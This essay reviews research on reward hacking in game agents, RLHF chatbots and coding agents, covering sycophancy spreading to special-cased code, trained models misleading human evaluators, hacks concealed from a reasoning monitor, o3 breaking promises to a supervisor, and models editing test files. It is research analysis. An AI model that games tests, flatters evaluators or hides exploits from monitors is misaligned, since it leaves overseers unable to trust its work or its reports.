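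Some of these judges saw only the source code and still images of the page. Policies trained against them exploited this by writing longer and longer code for the page's appearance and behaviour, which raised the score. The team then built a judge that operates the page in a browser and scores recordings of it. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and the pages scored better on held-out tasks. OpenAI had solved the robot-hand problem in much the same way in 2017, by giving the evaluators a better view.

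The Qwen team also trained on software engineers' reactions to its coding assistant. It used the reactions directly rather than fitting a reward model to them, because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the gap between such a model and what users want. But few users give explicit ratings, so the reward still depended on the judgement of a language model, which classified the reactions in more than 500,000 exchanges. Excluding users' opening requests, it labelled 3.5% positive, 20.0% negative and the rest neutral.

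Training can rely on a judging model even when tests supply the reward. The Qwen team uses one to discard tasks whose tests do not match the task description. Measured against human labels, the judge scored 91 out of 100 at spotting unclear descriptions and 81 at spotting mismatched tests, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Flawed tests that the judge misses remain in training.

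Conventional reward models are also still in use. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in early 2026. To encourage a "Nerdy" personality, the company had built a reward model, which gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. Policies trained against it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those policies' replies, and the new models picked up the habit, just as supervised training had passed on o4-mini's cheating in Countdown-Code.

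## Experiments on whether pleasing a judge leads to gaming a test

In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating spread from one task to another, but a program graded both tasks. Since 2024, researchers have looked for a link between the flattering chatbots of 2023 and later coding agents. They have rewarded models for pleasing people and then given them coding tasks with weak tests, and they have trained models on such tasks first and then checked for flattery. The results have been mixed.

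### From agreeable answers to special-cased code

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) is the most direct attempt, though it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models. It built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a dishonest or unhelpful answer earns the higher score, and trained the model on four sets that invite hacks already seen in real models, such as sycophancy. In one of these four, a person asks about something that happened out of their sight, and the model earns a point for repeating what the person believes.

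The other four sets tested whether the habit spread. One gave the model a programming problem, three test cases and two finished solutions. One test case contained a mistake, so the good solution failed it. The bad solution only special-cased the three tests. The prompt asked for the best solution and mentioned that the tests would decide the evaluation.

In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Afterwards, it hacked 2.6 times as often as before, on average across the four test sets. It chose the special-cased code 19 percentage points more often. The smallest increase, 1 percentage point, came in a task where an email assistant could hide a message accusing it of misconduct.

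The model reasoned in a scratchpad that the scoring ignored. Based on GPT-4's labels for samples of this reasoning, the model more often considered what the other person believed and how its answer would be evaluated after it had been trained. The researchers suggest that training on several hackable tasks strengthens whatever reasoning raises the score in all of them, and that this reasoning carries over to new tasks.

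Parts of the set-up may have encouraged the result. The instructions described the scratchpad as "hidden from preference model and human", which could itself have led the model to think about evaluation. The model also chose between two solutions instead of writing one, and the prompt had told it that the outcome would depend on the tests, so when it picked the code that passed, it was partly following the prompt.

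A second set of experiments had a better control. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on answers from an approval-seeking version of GPT-4 or put those answers in the prompt as examples. For comparison, they used answers from a version of GPT-4 told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The approval-seeking answers led to 1.3 to 2 times as much hacking on new tasks as the best baseline, so extra practice with the format can't explain the whole effect.

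*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) used a longer sequence of tasks, from political flattery to a chance to tamper with the reward itself. The model rarely tampered, and retraining it not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering without eliminating it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) object that the rewards in that study were brittle and designed to be hacked. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* shows that a model can progress from flattery to tampering, but not that ordinary training causes this.

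### Wrong work that people approve

Wen and colleagues used more ordinary rewards. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with a standard RLHF method and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one reward model on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two language models, and another on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

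The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how much more often they approved the models' work after training, and how often they approved wrong work. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

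| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved, but between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model's training than before. They had not become careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. When the researchers instead trained models on the true measure of correctness, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on the reward.

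The paper's results can be explained without deliberate deception, though its title suggests something close to it. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. A reward for convincing arguments favours consistent ones, even when they support the wrong answer.

In the programming experiment, gaming carried over from tests to human evaluators. The model trained on two simple tests per problem, and its wrong programs then passed all three to five unseen tests that some evaluators wrote themselves. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

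This transfer can be explained without a general disposition to cheat. The evaluators checked programs in much the same way as the reward did, so code that exploited one set of simple tests also passed the other. The question-answering task used human judgement for both the reward and the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether a model that learns to please people will game an automated test.

### From coding exploits to flattery

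Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report transfer in both directions between sycophancy and code gaming. They trained a policy to exploit a frozen reward model in one setting and then measured its behaviour in another. Training on code exploits raised sycophancy, measured by how the model responded when a user disputed a correct answer, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming, such as special-casing, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

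Ordinary reinforcement learning aimed directly at each behaviour raised sycophancy from the same starting rate to 71.8%, and code gaming to 60.8%. The indirect training produced nearly two thirds of the direct increase in sycophancy and over two fifths of the increase in code gaming.

But this policy also earned reward for evading an exploit detector, which ordinary RLHF doesn't directly reward. Practising exploits that the detector would miss could have taught it a more general habit of exploitation than a chatbot or coding agent would learn in normal training. The policy also trained against a learned reward model in each setting, so the study did not compare a learned judge with a plain test suite.

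Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less transfer. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks. They tested it on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by hacking. On the part built from LiveCodeBench problems, the hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%.

Khursheed and colleagues looked for hacking outside agentic coding using *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of tasks that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025. Each prompt describes a flawed way of grading the answer, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". Only 100 of the 1,073 tasks involve code. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on small hacks of both writing and coding tasks, and that mixture can't by itself show whether one kind of hacking leads to the other.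 But the collection is a useful test for a model that has learned only coding hacks. Khursheed and colleagues found that the hacking rate on these tasks rose only slightly.

This is weak evidence against a shared disposition because gpt-oss-20b already hacked these tasks often, which left less room for an increase. The rate also rose only slightly on the part of ImpossibleBench built from SWE-bench, so the hacking barely generalized even to another set of coding tasks.

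The study's other models give better evidence that one of the two behaviours can change without the other. Before the coding exercise, Khursheed and colleagues had trained some versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions hacked the tasks in *School of Reward Hacks* less than the original model did, but hacked the SWE-bench tasks about as often. Reinforcement learning then taught them to hack code, yet they still hacked *School of Reward Hacks* less than the original model did after the same training. If a single disposition controlled both behaviours, it would be hard to explain why training on the constitution reduced only one of them.

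### How far exploits spread within coding

Even among coding tasks, the spread of exploits depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular phrase as a comment. In a harder one, the grading program computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted code, so the code can replace those inputs with cases that have known answers.

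EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of these types and then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use them.

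EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller Qwen 3 models. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The small measured increase overstated the hacking, because it included some honest but buggy solutions that a weak grading program had passed. A model trained on exploitable tests will therefore not necessarily learn to exploit them, let alone another kind of grader.

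Training a model on mild hacks can also make it more likely to carry out serious ones. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, GPT-4.1's rate of successful hacks that did serious harm rose from 28% to 78% after fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm. Its rate of hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50% after fine-tuning on tasks without oversight. The tasks varied in subject but had a similar structure, so the model may have learned a pattern specific to them. To go from flattering a judge to gaming a test suite, a model would have to recognize an opportunity that looks quite different.

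### Hacking the task while satisfying the monitor

A policy can also exploit two graders in the same training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

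In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so the 61% fall in hacking-related words overstates how many it concealed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the result alongside evidence that Gemini models can control their written reasoning better than OpenAI's models can. That ability may make it easier for Gemini models to learn to leave hacks out of their reasoning.

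As in OpenAI's 2025 study, the model learned to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning while continuing to hack its tasks. But training directly targeted both the solutions and the reasoning, so the model could have learned each behaviour separately.

### Siding with the grader

A common source of flattery and special-casing would have to be more general than a tendency to agree or to edit test files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one candidate, *reward-seeking*, which it defines as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model might flatter when it expects a person's approval to count and special-case when it expects a test suite to decide.

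To measure this, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognize a test.

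The researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It generally identified the right party, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the preference changed comparatively little over the run. A general improvement in absorbing documents would probably have strengthened those preferences too.

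The effect also extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, with a similar change on a second task that tempted the model to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues caution that the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Because the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, a failure to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret.

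The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. A preference for comprehensions has nothing to do with editing tests, which the documents never mentioned. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to game tests seems to have increased responsiveness to a grader's preferences in general.

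This is the strongest evidence here for a shared disposition, but it doesn't show that gaming tests makes a model sycophantic. The grader in the documents was an automated program. When its preferences conflicted with those of users, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 29 points to 83 in gpt-oss-120b. The model trained to hack gave users' wishes less weight relative to the grader's, while a sycophantic model would defer to the user. A reward-seeking model should flatter users only if it predicts that flattery will earn reward, and the experiment did not measure flattery.

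Differences in training variety may help explain why some exploits spread and others do not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. That fits the 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on four kinds of task and its hacking transferred to code. But Redwood's models trained only on coding tasks and still became more responsive to the grader. A direct test would keep the model and the amount of training fixed, vary the number of different graders, and measure hacking on a grader not used in training.

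## The case for one mechanism and the case for a changed target

A habit that carried over from one grader to another would be evidence of a common mechanism. A lack of transfer wouldn't rule one out, because a model could learn flattery and special-casing for the same reason without either habit leading to the other. To judge that possibility, we need to look at how each kind of grader errs and how training affects the model when it does.

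### A definition that ignores the grader

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. It compares two ways of scoring a policy, and it makes no difference whether a programmer, a person or a neural network produced the scores. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average total proxy reward that a policy π earns, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average total by the designers' real standard. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

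$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Training that moves from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and none for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher is never worth less to the owner, because it gains at least 1 point from those rooms and loses at most 1 from the kitchen.

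The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks these two policies the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when policies can choose at random without restriction, a proxy that is safe by their definition must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

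They prove that every finite list of policies has a safe proxy that ranks them somewhat differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension. With two policies, for example, a proxy that neither ties nor reverses them has to rank them as the true reward does. A language model chooses its words at random, so it is closer to the unrestricted case, though no network can represent every possible policy.

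The definition applies to test suites as well as cleaning robots. The function that stored the right answers for "tree", "sky" and "banana" earns full reward but is useless for any other word. A perfect vowel counter would also earn full reward, and this tie would not make the rewards hackable. But a function that counts vowels and wrongly includes *y* fails on "sky" and earns no reward, although it is right about every word without a *y*. The rewards are hackable because the stored answers earn more than this more useful function. This may be part of the reason that coding agents often cheat on hard problems, where the alternative is an honest attempt that fails.

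However, this definition is too broad to show that two failures have the same cause. Under it, nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, including many that never cause trouble. For example, a proxy that rewards only clean dishes is hackable because a policy could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, scoring very well on the true reward and badly on the proxy. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so this case is not a practical concern.

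Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discuss a less strict definition from a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A summarizer that has declined from its best point but still beats the model it started from does not yet count as a failure under this definition. Much of what researchers measured as overoptimization therefore counts as a failure under only one of the two definitions.

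### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy will rank some policies wrongly, but not that training will reach those policies. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe conditions under which training must reach such policies. In their model, people value several qualities, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some of these qualities.

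One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is measured as a number, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy at first corrects a real imbalance, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four qualities are at 5. The proxy can still rise after that. If no quality can fall below 0, the proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

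The proof that ignored qualities end up at their minimum takes one step. If any of them is above its minimum, the optimizer can still raise the proxy by giving up a little of that quality for more of something the proxy counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact conditions under which the total can end up arbitrarily low. Roughly, gains in the counted qualities must be unable to make up for unlimited losses in the others, and some ignored quality must be able to fall far enough.

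Wang and colleagues call their version of this idea the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. Every grader reduces many features of an output to one score, so very different outputs can receive the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument with the right final answer. Reward models lose the context behind people's judgements, AI judges pass on their own blind spots, and tests don't measure how the policy arrived at its answer. Wang and colleagues add that policies and graders adapt to each other during training, often in ways that preserve these gaps.

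The hypothesis explains some failures better than others. If a good output and a bad one get the same score, the reward does not directly favour the bad one. Wang and colleagues answer that the bad one often takes less effort to produce, which is plausible for stored answers and fabricated proofs. But the 2020 reward model scored broken summaries higher than good ones. Calling this compression hides the difference between a grader that doesn't measure a quality and one that estimates it wrongly.

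In the website example, the proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly, yet the true value still rises and then falls. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require prediction errors. Omissions from the proxy, prediction errors, or both can produce a similar curve.

### How rewarded habits spread

The best argument for one mechanism concerns training itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a trait's average level changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with fitness. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of fitness. The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy has the same structure.

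The paper illustrates this with a small artificial policy. The reward depends on the quality of each action, while a separate trait correlates with quality but does not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Training could not change the frequency of a trait that no action displayed. The argument does not depend on who or what assigned the reward, so it applies equally to long answers, flattery and special-cased code.

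*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns a similar idea into a prediction. Its developers wanted to know which behaviours would spread in reinforcement learning, given a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. For the training algorithm GRPO, they estimate that each batch changes the logarithm of a behaviour's weight by

$$\Delta\theta = c\, f\, \bar{A},$$

where *f* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is how far those attempts score above the average for their group, in standard deviations, and *c* is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in 20% of attempts gains weight 20 times as fast as one in 1% of attempts, if both have the same advantage. The developers compared predicted and actual changes in reward across 318 training runs. They found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted the changes in behaviour better than starting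 frequency alone.

The formula also implies that a constant incentive can produce a sudden change. Suppose cheating always raises an attempt's score by a fixed amount. While cheating is rare, few attempts reinforce it, so it spreads slowly at first and much faster as it becomes common. By this formula, going from 1% of attempts to 10% takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%. A developer who looked at the true reward might see nothing wrong for most of the run.

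The same reasoning helps explain why varied training should favour general strategies, as Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research predict with their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. If training is split equally among 20 environments, a trick that works in only one of them, and that the policy uses in half its attempts there, appears in 2.5% of all attempts. A habit of working out how the grader will score each task might appear in 10% of attempts in every environment. If both give the same advantage, the general habit gains weight four times as fast under the formula because it appears four times as often.

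*Physics of RL* explores this trade-off in a toy mathematical model. The less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to take over. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight, so even a very rare tendency could take over if training were varied enough.

Reward-seeking would be a common mechanism in a strong sense, but useful general skills such as arithmetic also spread because they help in many environments, and learning arithmetic isn't reward hacking. The theory explains why training favors general strategies, but not which one a model will find.

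Results are also mixed. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment with OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards. vigji did not find the same increase in reward-seeking. Yang and colleagues report that OLMo 3 did become more likely to match users' opinions during this kind of training. If the two studies used comparable versions, the added sycophancy probably had a cause other than increased reward-seeking.

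### Errors that can be read, learned or argued for

Those who think the target changed can accept all this and still object that it leaves out what developers most need to know, which is where the error is and how to fix it.

The CoastRunners score was a written rule that gave points for targets, so a designer who asked how else a boat might collect them could have found the lagoon before training began. The rule overvalued circling equally throughout training. A reward model contains no such rule to inspect, and its errors, unlike those of a test suite, matter more as the policy moves away from the comparisons used to train the reward model.

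Unlike either of these graders, a human rater can be persuaded by the policy's output that a wrong answer is right. An argument cannot change whether a program returns the right number, but a coding agent may be able to edit the test that checks the number. A chatbot trained with RLHF had no comparable access to its reward model.

These differences affect which remedies make sense. Averaging several reward models can cancel some of their errors, but rerunning the same test suite gives the same result. A KL penalty keeps a policy's output near text on which the reward model is fairly accurate, but it may not prevent the policy from storing the answers to three tests, since code that does this may look much like ordinary code.

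A result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell helps defend the case for a single mechanism. In another version of their model, the person revises the proxy at regular intervals, based on how resources are then divided. They prove that these revisions can make the robot useful even if it always takes the worst path the current proxy allows. Fresh comparisons, patched game rules and new tests all follow this pattern, since each uses the policy's latest behaviour to correct the score.

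The pattern depends on someone being able to see what has gone wrong. A rater who dislikes the result can correct an exploit through fresh comparisons without understanding it, but patching a test requires someone to recognize the trick and work out a rule that excludes it.

### A return to written scores

Test suites have more in common with the CoastRunners score than with a reward model. Programmers write both the tests and the game score, and both apply their rules exactly and fail mainly through what they leave out. In that respect, the move to test suites looks like a return to hand-written scores after a few years of learned ones.

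The four levels of exploitation in the survey by Wang and colleagues support this reading, though they were probably not looking for it. They place long answers and sycophancy at the level of surface features, and test rewriting and tricks with camera angles at the level of the environment. The 2017 robot hand therefore belongs with the coding agents, not with the chatbots that came between them.

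The hand fits poorly with another part of their account, in which exploitation moves up the levels as policies become more capable. The hand reached the highest level without any ability to reason about its evaluators, because its position affected what they could see. What a policy can exploit depends on what it can affect as well as on how capable it is. Chatbots could only write text, so the text was all they could adapt to the grader.

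Coding agents are only partly a return to the game agents' situation, though. An agent in a boat race finds exploits by trying actions, while a language model has already learned what tests are for and how programmers cheat on them before reinforcement learning begins. Reward models and learned judges have also stayed in use.

### Sudden collapse and smooth decline

If written and learned scores fail differently, the difference might show in how quality declines. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied nine hand-written proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes, the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five,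 quality dropped suddenly at a certain size, which they call a *phase transition*.

In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway while slowing the other traffic only slightly, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping it can produce a higher average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all 21 to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the waiting car stays put and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.6, even though the waiting car never completes its commute.

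Whether larger networks did worse on the true reward depended on the kind of mistake in the proxy. They did worse with one of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and with three of the four that measured the wrong thing, such as speed in place of commuting time. They also did worse with the remaining proxy, which monitored speed on only part of the road. In Riverraid, a badly weighted proxy did no harm as networks grew but lowered the true reward when training ran longer, so a test that varies only network size can miss a problem.

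Gao and colleagues found smooth curves for reward models, and a larger policy overoptimized no sooner than a smaller one. This is weak evidence that learned scores fail gradually where written ones fail suddenly, because Pan and colleagues plotted quality against the size of the network, while Gao and colleagues plotted it against distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues also compared only two policy sizes, one five times as large as the other, so they could easily have missed a threshold.

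Averaging may explain more of the contrast. The traffic policy makes essentially one choice, whether to let the car merge, so a change of strategy affects the whole result at once. A language model's average reward covers many prompts, so it could fall smoothly even if each prompt had its own tipping point. The Atari experiments fit this explanation because they used learned rewards in single games. Skalse and colleagues describe the failures of those frozen reward models as sudden collapses and group them with the failures Pan and colleagues found for hand-written rewards. Sudden drops in quality seem to depend more on the task than on the grader.

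The findings about network size are harder to reconcile. A larger network in the traffic simulator could carry out a strategy that a small one never found. The language models in the RLHF experiments had all learned to write before RLHF began, and even the small one could produce text that its reward model overrated. Extra capability may therefore increase exploitation mainly when the exploit is difficult. That would also fit the mixed results for coding agents, where some exploits require one edit and others require a long search.

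### The periods compared

The table separates reward models from human raters, although both belong to the RLHF period.

| | Written game scores | Reward models | Human raters | Test suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error is | What the rule leaves out | Unfamiliar outputs and learned biases | What raters miss, believe or prefer | What the tests leave out, and any access the agent has to them |
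| What removes it | A patch to the rule | Fresh comparisons, if raters dislike the exploit | A better view, clearer instructions or more expertise | New tests and restricted access |
| How quality declines | Suddenly in four of nine simulated cases | Smoothly on average over many prompts, abruptly in some games | Approval can rise while correctness stays flat | Sharply in some training runs |
| Whether abler policies exploit more | Often | No difference between two sizes of policy | Few measurements | Mixed results |

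The top two rows favour a changed target and group test suites with game scores. The bottom two don't clearly distinguish the graders, because the experiments differed in too many other ways.

Of the three possible meanings of "the same mechanism", the *same pressure* is the easiest to defend, since training in every period pushed an imperfect score upwards. But pressure alone doesn't determine the damage. In another Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points. Optimization only does harm if it leads to behaviour that the proxy overrates, and in this task it usually didn't. (Some agents did find a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive indefinitely.)

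The *same source of error* fits game scores and test suites well, and it at least partly fits raters who can't see the result clearly. All three can fail by leaving something out. An omission in a test suite resembles rater error in that more data of the same kind won't correct it. But a programmer can find the omission by reading the tests, and a policy can't pass a test through persuasion, so the omission belongs with the written game score. Prediction errors on unfamiliar outputs are the exception in this history, and most of the equations and remedies from the RLHF period address them.

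All these exploits are the same kind of act if we describe them abstractly enough. Skalse and colleagues count tampering with the reward as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that the line between tampering and other exploits is imprecise, since a reward could in principle penalize tampering if the situation being scored included its effects. On this view, padding an answer and rewriting a test file are both ways of reaching a state with an inflated score.

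The two exploits differ, however, in how often they appear at the start of training. Answers to any prompt vary in length, so training can reinforce even a slight preference for long ones from the first batch. A policy that has never edited a test file has got no reward for it, and as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows, training can't increase a trait that no output displays. This may be why answers grew longer in most RLHF runs, while only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on an exploitable puzzle learned to cheat. It would also explain why fewer than 200 bad examples had such a large effect on some of those models. The examples made the first few attempts to cheat more likely without changing the incentive.
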